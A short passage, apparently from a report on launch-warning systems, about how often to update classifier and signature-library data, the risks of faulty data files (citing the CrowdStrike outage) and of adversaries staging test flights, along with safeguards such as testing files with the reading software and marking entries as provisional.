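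If crossing a physical threshold triggered the launch alert, a faulty classifier could not suppress the warning, so faster updates would also be safer. In the earlier example, if this reduced the harm of a fault from 10,000 units to 1,000, C would fall from 18 to 9, and the best interval between updates would fall from six months to about four.

Data files can still cause serious failures. On 19 July 2024 a faulty data file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, although the program that read it had not changed that day. Warning crews could limit such a failure by testing each file with the exact software that will read it, then loading it at the backup control site first.

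Adding data quickly would also give an adversary a chance to mislead analysts. If one odd test flight could produce a new library entry within hours, analysts would have little time to consider whether the flight was staged. They could mark such an entry as provisional, so that crews know it depends on a single flight, and remove the mark only after comparing the recording with telemetry, radar tracks and later launches.
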